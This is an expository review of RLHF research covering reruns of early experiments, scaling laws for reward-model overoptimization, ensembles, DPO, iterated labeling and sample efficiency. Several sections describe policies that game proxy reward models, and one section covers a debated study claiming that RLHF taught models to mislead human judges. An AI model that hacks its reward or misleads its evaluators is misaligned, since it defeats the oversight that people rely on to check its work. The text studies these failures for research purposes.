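Rahtz reproduced the main results on a smaller scale. In the published code, *learning from human preferences*, Rahtz reports that policies learned the dot task and Pong from a simulated judge. Another policy learned from human choices to drive level with other cars in a version of Enduro with a time limit, so that the weather never changed. This took about two and a half hours, including an hour for the first 500 comparisons.

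Rahtz also left out several parts of the original method, including correcting for labeler error and choosing pairs by disagreement. Early trials suggested that training was more likely to succeed with random pairs, as Christiano and colleagues had found on some tasks.

Rahtz raised a doubt about the claim that few comparisons suffice, which the successful rerun can't settle. In Enduro, a judge ends up comparing clips from nearly every position a car can take on the road, so the reward model might be memorizing positions rather than learning what the judge wants. If so, a few hundred labels are enough only because the task has so few distinct situations.

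Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) is the closest rerun of the 2019 language experiments. Its code produced training curves nearly identical to those of OpenAI's code on the two style tasks, positive and descriptive writing. The new implementation therefore closely matches the original, but these curves track the reward model's score rather than readers' opinions of the text.

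Hugging Face did not reproduce the summarization half of the 2019 study. Part of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, and the old code ran on only one type of rented machine, at about $31 an hour. One training run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000. In the run that Hugging Face reported, the reward rose, but the policy did not learn to copy sentences from the post as it had in the original study, where copying was the most striking result. Because the training was brittle and there is so little evidence, the copying result is unconfirmed rather than refuted.

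The same project found an implementation difference whose effect grows with model size. Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters, divides each step by a measure of recent gradients plus a small constant. The software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch apply that constant differently, so identical settings give larger early steps in PyTorch. After two passes of training, the PyTorch policy had drifted about six times as far as the policy in OpenAI's version. The difference hardly affected performance with the smallest GPT-2 model, but it caused sharp jumps in KL divergence with GPT-2 XL, which is about 12 times as large. A fault that would spoil the experiment on a large model can therefore go unnoticed in a rerun on a small one.

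### Newer models on the same posts

Researchers still use the Reddit posts to test new training methods, and their baseline runs also serve as repeats of the original experiments. The most informative are in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), which kept the task but replaced the human labels with the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. These scores were used both to choose between training summaries and to grade the finished policies. Each figure below is the share of summaries that the reward model scored above the reference texts.

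| Starting model | Imitation only | Standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 31.6% | 80.5% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 28.1% | 47.3% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 27.5% | 64.9% |

Feedback beat imitation in every row. The smallest Pythia model with feedback did far better than one nearly seven times its size without it, which resembles OpenAI's result that feedback can outweigh a tenfold difference in size. The test favors feedback, though, because the same model produced the training labels and the grades. When Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, for both, the 1-billion-parameter policy's lead shrank but stayed large, at 57% against 30%.

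Performance did not improve steadily with size, as it had in the original experiments. After training with feedback, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia did worse than the 1-billion-parameter one. Only the smallest model was trained with more than one seed, and the largest used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so one bad run could account for the dip. Huang and colleagues had seen runs fail about as often as this explanation would require. It is harder to attribute the Qwen result to chance, because a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters beat a Pythia more than four times as large. This suggests that parameter count is a useful guide to performance only among models that had similar initial training.

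The gain from feedback also appears in *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), where GPT-4 preferred PPO summaries to those of the imitation-only model about 70% of the time, for both a Pythia and a Llama 2 model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) calls the Reddit task a classic and uses it to test a reward model that keeps changing along with the policy. The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a mistake in one could have passed to the others. Ackermann and colleagues built on the code of Huang and colleagues, and Shengyi Huang also led the Hugging Face project.

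Together, the reruns make it very unlikely that the gain from feedback was an accident of OpenAI's codebase, but they are much weaker evidence about current models. Reward-model accuracy rose by 2.2 points per doubling in model size, a trend that must flatten before it reaches the size of Kimi K3, which is a thousand times as large as the middle Pythia model. If the trend continued that far, a reward model would match people's choices about 88% of the time, yet researchers in the 2020 study agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Experiments between 1 and 7 billion parameters can't show where the flattening begins. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that larger policies gain less from RLHF and that the benefits of extra data and computing soon run out. An effect found in the early experiments may therefore have the same direction in frontier models but a different size.

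### A result that changed when the bugs were fixed

Reruns can also contradict a finding. Nakano and colleagues had worried in the WebGPT study that training on human judgments would reward answers that merely look well supported. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to confirm this. A model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In one setting, RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65%, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. A programming task gave a similar result. Wen and colleagues stressed that the effect came from standard training that was not designed to encourage deception.

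*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) began as an attempt to extend this work and ended up questioning it. The first rerun, with the original code, reproduced the training result: the reward went up and accuracy slipped. But the trained policies gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time, which led the team to examine the code.

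Researchers who tried to repeat the experiment found that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. It could therefore reward an answer only for sounding right, and a policy trained on that reward can learn little except how to persuade.

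Fluri and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. The reward hacking also disappeared.

It is less clear which change removed the reward hacking. In another run, the team kept the new model and answer format but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text does explain why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. But the reward hacking, defined as rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The new model or the new format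 must have played a part, but the team did not test them separately.

According to Fluri and colleagues, the original authors defended the shortened texts and limited information as part of a realistic picture of human evaluation, and the first author pointed out that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. The critics answered that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the 2024 paper mentioned neither design choice. The original authors have a point, because real labelers often can't check everything. But a labeler with too little time differs from a reward model that is given none of the story, and the result isn't evidence about standard training if developers would consider the setup broken.

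The critics retested one of three settings and did not repeat the study with human participants. They did not dispute the general idea that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun that experiment with the full text.

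## Tests with simulated judges of how optimization goes too far

Two of the early claims are that policies exploit a frozen reward model until fresh labels correct it, and that optimization past some point lowers true quality. The size of the reward model and the number of labels matter for both. Repeating an experiment can show that its result was no accident, but to measure how the result depends on these two factors, researchers have to train many reward models, optimize a policy against each one and check true quality at many points along the way. This is very expensive with human judges, because neighboring points differ only slightly and telling them apart takes many labels.

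### A model in place of the labelers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model for following written instructions. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

In each experiment, a policy generated two answers to a prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer counted as better. The researchers trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, usually on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized the policy against it with best-of-N or PPO. They graded the results with the gold model but did not use it further in training.

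The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so all were smaller than the judge they were trained to imitate. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled them so one point equaled one standard deviation of the gold scores.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this pattern with human judges and a single reward model. With a simulated judge, Gao and colleagues could plot and compare the curves for many reward models.

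One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. When it chose among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado stirring up sharp debris. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

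### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the gold score R for each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves with optimization, and β sets how strongly the decline offsets that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and must be fitted separately for each method.

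The researchers found these formulas by trying out different curves, so a good fit alone would not be strong evidence. The evidence for the best-of-N formula is stronger because they chose it when they had data only up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimization.

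With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-N formula becomes R = d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. The developer reaches that point by drawing about 148 answers.

| Answers drawn (N) | KL divergence in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
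| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, sixteen answers give 90% of the possible gain, and a developer who draws 1,000 loses only 5% of it. The gain disappears at 16 nats, but reaching that point would take 24 million answers per prompt, far more than anyone draws. With a reward model like this one, best-of-N would do little harm at practical values of N.

In general, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), so the peak is very sensitive to β. If a better reward model halves β to 0.125, the peak moves from 4 nats to 16 and doubles in height. The true reward would still decline past that point, but best-of-N could not get that far. Any figure for how many nats are safe therefore applies only to the reward model it was derived from.

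KL divergences in nats also can't be compared directly between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. With best-of-N, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the one before, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore takes far more KL both to improve the policy and to make it worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

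### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every reward model, so early improvement was similar, but β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so improvement continued for longer with larger ones. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count.

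More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, but the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is the most surprising result, because a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. It is encouraging for larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

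The KL penalty helped less than its wide use suggests. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most runs and varied it in one series. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and real improvement. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

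They also asked why quality falls, since optimizing against an inaccurate reward model doesn't necessarily reduce it. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed and independent of each other. If the noise has a third of the variance of the quality, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.75 points of true quality on average, so the policy keeps improving, though by less than its score suggests.

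Since the gold scores did fall, the proxies' errors can't have been noise of this kind. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to features that correlate with quality in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if the longer answer is usually the better one in the comparisons, a reward model can learn that longer is always better. This does little damage until the policy starts writing answers much longer than any the reward model has seen. On this view, β measures how badly the reward model judges unfamiliar answers, which would explain why β shrinks as reward models grow.

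### Combining several reward models

If each reward model makes different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several of them at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using groups of five reward models that were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter model served as the judge, and in some runs the researchers randomly flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among people.

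The method of combining reward models' scores can change which answer is chosen. Suppose five reward models give a sound answer scores close to 1.0, the lowest being 0.9, and give a defective answer 3.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The defective answer has the higher average, 1.1, because one model badly overrates it. Using each answer's lowest score instead favors the sound answer, 0.9 to 0.5. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models has a similar effect.

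For best-of-N, both cautious methods removed the decline over the whole range Coste and colleagues tested, up to 12,500 answers or about 8.4 nats. Plain averaging still overoptimized when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods only reduced the decline, and removing it also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to prevent the decline, and it also prevented much of the improvement.

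Coste and colleagues reported best-of-N gains of up to about 75% over single reward models, measured at 12,500 answers. By that point a single reward model may be well past its peak, so a developer who stopped at the right N for the single model would see a smaller difference.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues got a less favorable result using comparisons made by people. At each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each language model. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed on optimized outputs. When two reward models with different initial training were each used to select the best of 16 answers, their selections differed more than half the time.

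Groups of reward models with different initial training did best. In a best-of-N test on the Reddit posts, the summaries they chose beat the imitation-only model's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for groups that differed only in later training and 85% for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, they also reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

Overoptimization remained because all five reward models in a group made some of the same mistakes. In the data on helpful answers, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of answers did, both when the policy was trained with the whole group and when it was trained with any one of three of its members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the source, and a policy rewarded for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Taking the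 lowest of the five scores can't prevent any of this, because all five models score these outputs too highly.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the same limit. As a group grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that is best for the members' shared average. That policy is also the best by the true reward if the members' errors cancel out, but if the members share a bias, the group converges on that bias.

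Two differences may explain why the experiments disagree. Coste and colleagues added errors to their labels at random, and random errors tend to cancel. Human comparisons contain consistent tastes, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, which every reward model trained on them learns. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy until it had nearly stopped changing, whereas Coste and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and may have stopped before some of the decline appeared.

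### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that optimization can also go too far with DPO, even though DPO has no reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with the reference texts.

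As KL divergence increased, quality rose and then fell for all three methods. When the constraint was weak, most of the policies peaked after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The decline doesn't require long optimization against a fixed score, since it began before the model had seen all the comparisons once.

DPO treats β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as the reward of an answer, where β is now the strength of the constraint. Training increases the difference between the rewards of the better and worse answers but doesn't fix the level of either, so both answers can become less likely as long as the worse one drops faster. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which the comparisons may contain no information about. Rafailov and colleagues traced the decline to this lack of constraint. They also found that the answers lost some probability during the initial improvement,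 so the loss is not a fault in itself.

Model size mattered more here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model did so later and showed little or no decline under IPO. But in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy may do better because it scores responses more accurately. That would fit the finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization.

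The reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well, with GPT-4's win rates used in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports a rise and fall in win rate but can't determine the exact formula. Win rates still declined after a correction for length, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

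### Fresh labels in rounds

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploits in Atari games only when the reward model was frozen. For language models, developers usually collect new labels in rounds and retrain the reward model and the policy after each round.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what this should achieve. If k rounds each cover an equal share of a total distance d, and α and β stay the same throughout, the final gold score is

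R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, a single round gives a score of 4.2 and four rounds give 7.7. Each round stops while the policy is still improving quickly, and the next uses a reward model trained on the policy's latest answers. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, since it would predict unlimited improvement.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the judge, the same 7-billion-parameter model that Coste and colleagues used, compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.

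After one round, policies with a divergence above about 200 nats collapsed to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The decline shrank with every round but did not vanish, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did best, as expected, since they had up to four times as much data. Reward models trained only on the newest labels still prevented the collapse, though they had no more data than in the first round. Using recent labels therefore helps even when the amount of data stays the same, as the Atari experiments had suggested.

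Fresh labels helped much less once a policy had overoptimized. When Wolf and colleagues let each round continue from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though the labels were new and correct. By then the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them much. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, labels arrived throughout training. In this setting, then, fresh labels prevent exploitation only if they come early enough and the developer is willing to discard an overoptimized policy.

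The experiment by Wolf and colleagues isn't a fair test of the forecast by Gao and colleagues, which assumes short rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, which took the policies well past their peak in the early rounds.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can make over-optimization worse. The policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns, but ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward model as fixed. In what they call alignment collapse, the policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the error.

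They first showed this in a simulation where the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space and a small neural network learned to score it. They retrained the network on the 50 most recent points, all with correct scores. The policy approached the best point at first and then drifted away. This collapse was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network often did much better. When a small network corrects its error in one region, it can create a new one elsewhere, and the evidence against the old error soon drops out of the 50 points it trains on.

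Their remedy lowers the score of answers that the next reward model is likely to mark down. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected policy beat the ordinary one in 63% of decided comparisons when the correction could use the simulated judge's true preferences, and in 55% when it had to estimate the error from changes between successive reward models. The correction helped, but these results don't show that ordinary training had collapsed. The researchers also retrained only the final layer of the reward model, and their theory predicts trouble for models limited in this way.

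### Whether a better reward model could escape

In all these experiments, larger reward models, more labels or more frequent labels reduced the decline. Two pieces of theory bear on whether a good enough reward model would remove it altogether.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and a developer could optimize the proxy to any degree without lowering the expected true reward.

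Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must clean each room fully or not at all, this proxy is safe, because a set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is not safe, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

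The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans each room half the time, for an expected proxy score of 1.0 and a true value of 1.5. If it switches to cleaning the attic 60% of the time, the bedroom 50% and the kitchen never, the proxy score rises to 1.1 but the true value falls to 1.1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action, and two such sums with different weights always disagree about some small change in those frequencies. With a finite list of policies, safe proxies that differ from the true reward exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version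 of that result, which requires that the action frequencies of the listed policies do not all lie on one line.

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so it resembles the robot that acts at random. No realistic improvement would therefore make a learned reward model safe in this strict sense. But the theorem proves only that a harmful change exists. Training may never produce that change, and the harm may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimization. The experiments address that question more directly, and in them better reward models delay the harm.

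The other piece of theory, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), concerns the KL penalty. It treats the reward model's score as true quality plus an error and examines how often the error is extremely large. Extreme values are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions than in light-tailed ones, such as the normal, where they become rare at least exponentially fast.

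Suppose the chance that the starting policy's answer scores above t is 1/t². Only one answer in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points or more, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08 nats. Giving answers that score above one million on just one in 100,000 prompts raises the average as much, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The score can thus rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, and if the extreme scores are all errors, true quality does not change.

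This can't happen with light tails, because a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without bound. Gao and colleagues instead observed a decline, which again suggests that the errors of real reward models are tied to particular kinds of answer.

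Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. The best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This extreme failure therefore looks unlikely for reward models of that type. It is impossible when the reward has a fixed maximum, and many of the rubric scores that developers now use have one. Light tails and a fixed maximum don't prevent the ordinary decline, which the experiments produced without any sign of heavy tails.

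### From simulated judges to people

The rise and fall also occurs with human judges, but it is an open question whether the measured size of the effect and the remedies for it carry over from simulated judges to human ones.

One reason for doubt is that a gold model is itself a reward model, often with the same architecture and much of the same training data as the proxies, so it may miss the same flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues could check this because they used two automatic judges, one trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and another, Google's PaLM 2, that was not. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking. Testing with a closely related judge can therefore make a remedy look better than it is.

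A gold model also makes mistakes, which the experiment treats as truth. When the proxy chose among 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes, it picked a sentence about potholes. The gold model scored that sentence at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given "A sponge". Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want, so exploits that fool the gold model count as improvements. With human judges, the total effect should therefore be larger than the simulations suggest, but the simulations can't measure how much larger.

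Newer tests use much larger judges but share this limitation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and found that the best achievable gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. They left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

It is harder to justify extending these findings to frontier models. The policies in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters and wrote a single answer to each prompt, and the learned reward models gave each answer one score without first reasoning about it. The trends with size are mostly reassuring, but they come from settings where the judge was at least about as large as the policy. A person judging a frontier model's work on a long programming task may understand that work less well than the model does. Gao and colleagues considered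 their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

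## How many comparisons are needed

In the simulated experiments, larger datasets and fresh labels both delayed overoptimization. Because people have to produce the labels, developers want to know how few they need. Researchers call this sample efficiency, but they use the term for three different measurements. Christiano and colleagues counted the labels a policy needed to learn one task. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much each doubling of the data improved a reward model's accuracy. The third measurement is how much the final answers improve, which is the only one users notice. A dataset can be large enough by one of these measures and far too small by another.

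### From one task to a general assistant

Christiano and colleagues needed 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot one movement, and Ziegler and colleagues needed 5,000 to make a language model write cheerfully. In both cases the judges conveyed a single preference. A general assistant has to debug programs and turn down dangerous requests, and what makes an answer good differs between these tasks. If training on one task didn't help with any other, a hundred tasks at 5,000 comparisons each would take half a million.

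Reward models seem to apply much of what they learn from one kind of comparison to another. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained them on pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users' votes show which answer they preferred. A model trained only on the mathematics board predicted people's choices between chatbot answers as well as one trained on the whole site, and both were right about 63% of the time.

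A policy can lose skills that its training comparisons leave out. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used five public datasets to train the same language models with DPO. A dataset made up entirely of programming comparisons raised a Llama model's score on a coding test from 58% to 71% but lowered its score on a science reasoning test from 55% to 45%. A Qwen model gained almost as much on coding without that loss. Experiments with a few thousand labels on one task are therefore a poor guide to how many an assistant needs.

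Public datasets have grown much larger since 2020. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered pairs from more than 40 public sources into what they believed was the largest curated collection so far. Other collections come from websites where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses votes from one such site, LMArena, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes another, run by the French government.

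| Collection | Date | Comparisons | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | Hired labelers |
| Stack Exchange pairs, Wang and colleagues | May 2025 | About 15 million | Forum votes |
| SynPref-40M, Liu and colleagues | July 2025 | 40 million, of which 26 million passed curation | Public datasets, with labels from people and models |
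| Arena Human Preference 140K | July 2025 | 135,634 | Visitors to LMArena |
| *compar:IA* | February 2026 | 250,000 | Visitors to the French site |

The largest collection has about 600 times as many pairs as the 2020 dataset, while the two sets of visitors' votes have only about two and four times as many. Most of the growth has come from judgments that people made for other purposes or that models supplied. Most leading developers keep their comparisons private, so the table can't show what they use.

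### What more data does for a reward model

In the 2020 experiment, each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so each further point required more comparisons than the last. At that rate, a team with 8,000 comparisons would need about 7,000 more to gain one point, and a team with 64,000 would need about 56,000 more.

To test how far such improvement continues, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, then measured their errors on 12 test sets from other sources. Models of every size kept improving with more data on tests where one of the two answers contained a planted mistake or missed the question. On tests where one answer was verifiably correct, as in mathematics, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. More data brought no clear improvement on tests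 of which answer people or AI judges preferred.

The flat result on the tests of taste matters most for the old finding, because those tests come closest to what Stiennon and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues attribute the result partly to style. Their models became more neutral about length and formatting as the data grew, while some of the tests favor longer, richer answers. Votes on a technical forum may also carry little information about what chatbot users like. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that more data on one kind of preference will keep improving predictions about another.

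The forum votes were more useful as preparation for training on human preferences. When Wang and colleagues then trained the same models on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples, those first trained on forum votes generalized better. The gains were largest with little human data, and passed 10% on some tests. Askell and colleagues had found a similar benefit in 2021 with at most 5,000 pairs. So the number of new human labels a reward model needs depends heavily on the preference data it has already been trained on.

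The claim that reward models gain more from parameters than from data needs a similar qualification. Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models on the same 26 million pairs. For those built on Qwen3, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion, so size still helps when the data stay the same. But their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 75.2, beating the 73.8 of the best earlier open model, which was about forty times as large at 70 billion parameters. Part of that lead may come from Qwen3 being a newer base model, rather than from the data.

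Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better answers, either. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on newer and harder tests sometimes improved, sometimes got worse and sometimes stayed the same.

### A ceiling on the gain

Aouad and colleagues studied final quality directly. They asked how much a policy can gain from M comparisons if it may move at most K nats from its starting point, and proved that the average gain has a ceiling:

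gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among all possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. Ignoring constants, the ceiling is proportional to the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The square root and the logarithm come from picking the best of many answers. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 random answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before because very good answers are so rare. For large n, the best answer's average distance above the mean approaches √(2 log n) standard deviations.

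Both K and M limit how many candidates a policy can effectively choose from. A policy that stays within K nats can be about as selective as one that picks the best of e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model nothing is known about any others. The policy therefore has to choose among the compared answers that suit the prompt, of which there are at most about 2pM.

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a policy that comes close to the ceiling. It compares every pair in a set of answers to produce a full ranking. Ranking 100 answers this way uses 4,950 comparisons, and in general M comparisons can rank about √(2M) answers. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the resulting gain is below the ceiling by a factor of only about √2 when M and K are large. If the judges make random errors, ranking the answers by their share of wins still works, because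 the errors average out over many opponents.

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8. If K is large enough not to matter, this raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. If the policy may move only 5 nats, the bare formula gives no benefit beyond about 150 comparisons, since e^5 is 148. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

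The 41% figure leaves out p. If only one answer in a thousand suits a given prompt, the full formula gives a ceiling 2.6 times as high at a million comparisons as at a thousand. A general assistant is more like this low-p case, so it keeps benefiting from data for longer than a narrow task, which is like a high p because almost every comparison bears on every prompt and extra labels soon add little.

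The 2020 experiment covered a much smaller range, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Over that range, the bare formula predicts that the ceiling rises by 11%, and Stiennon and colleagues saw reward-model accuracy rise by about 3 percentage points. Both results show slow returns, but they don't confirm each other, because accuracy gives equal weight to every pair in the test set, while the gain depends on whether the reward model can identify the very best answers.

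To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. It compared answers that a 4-billion-parameter model had written to 1,000 prompts from LMArena. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose one of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each number of candidates, the researchers averaged the judge's scores for the chosen answers, and they recorded the highest average.

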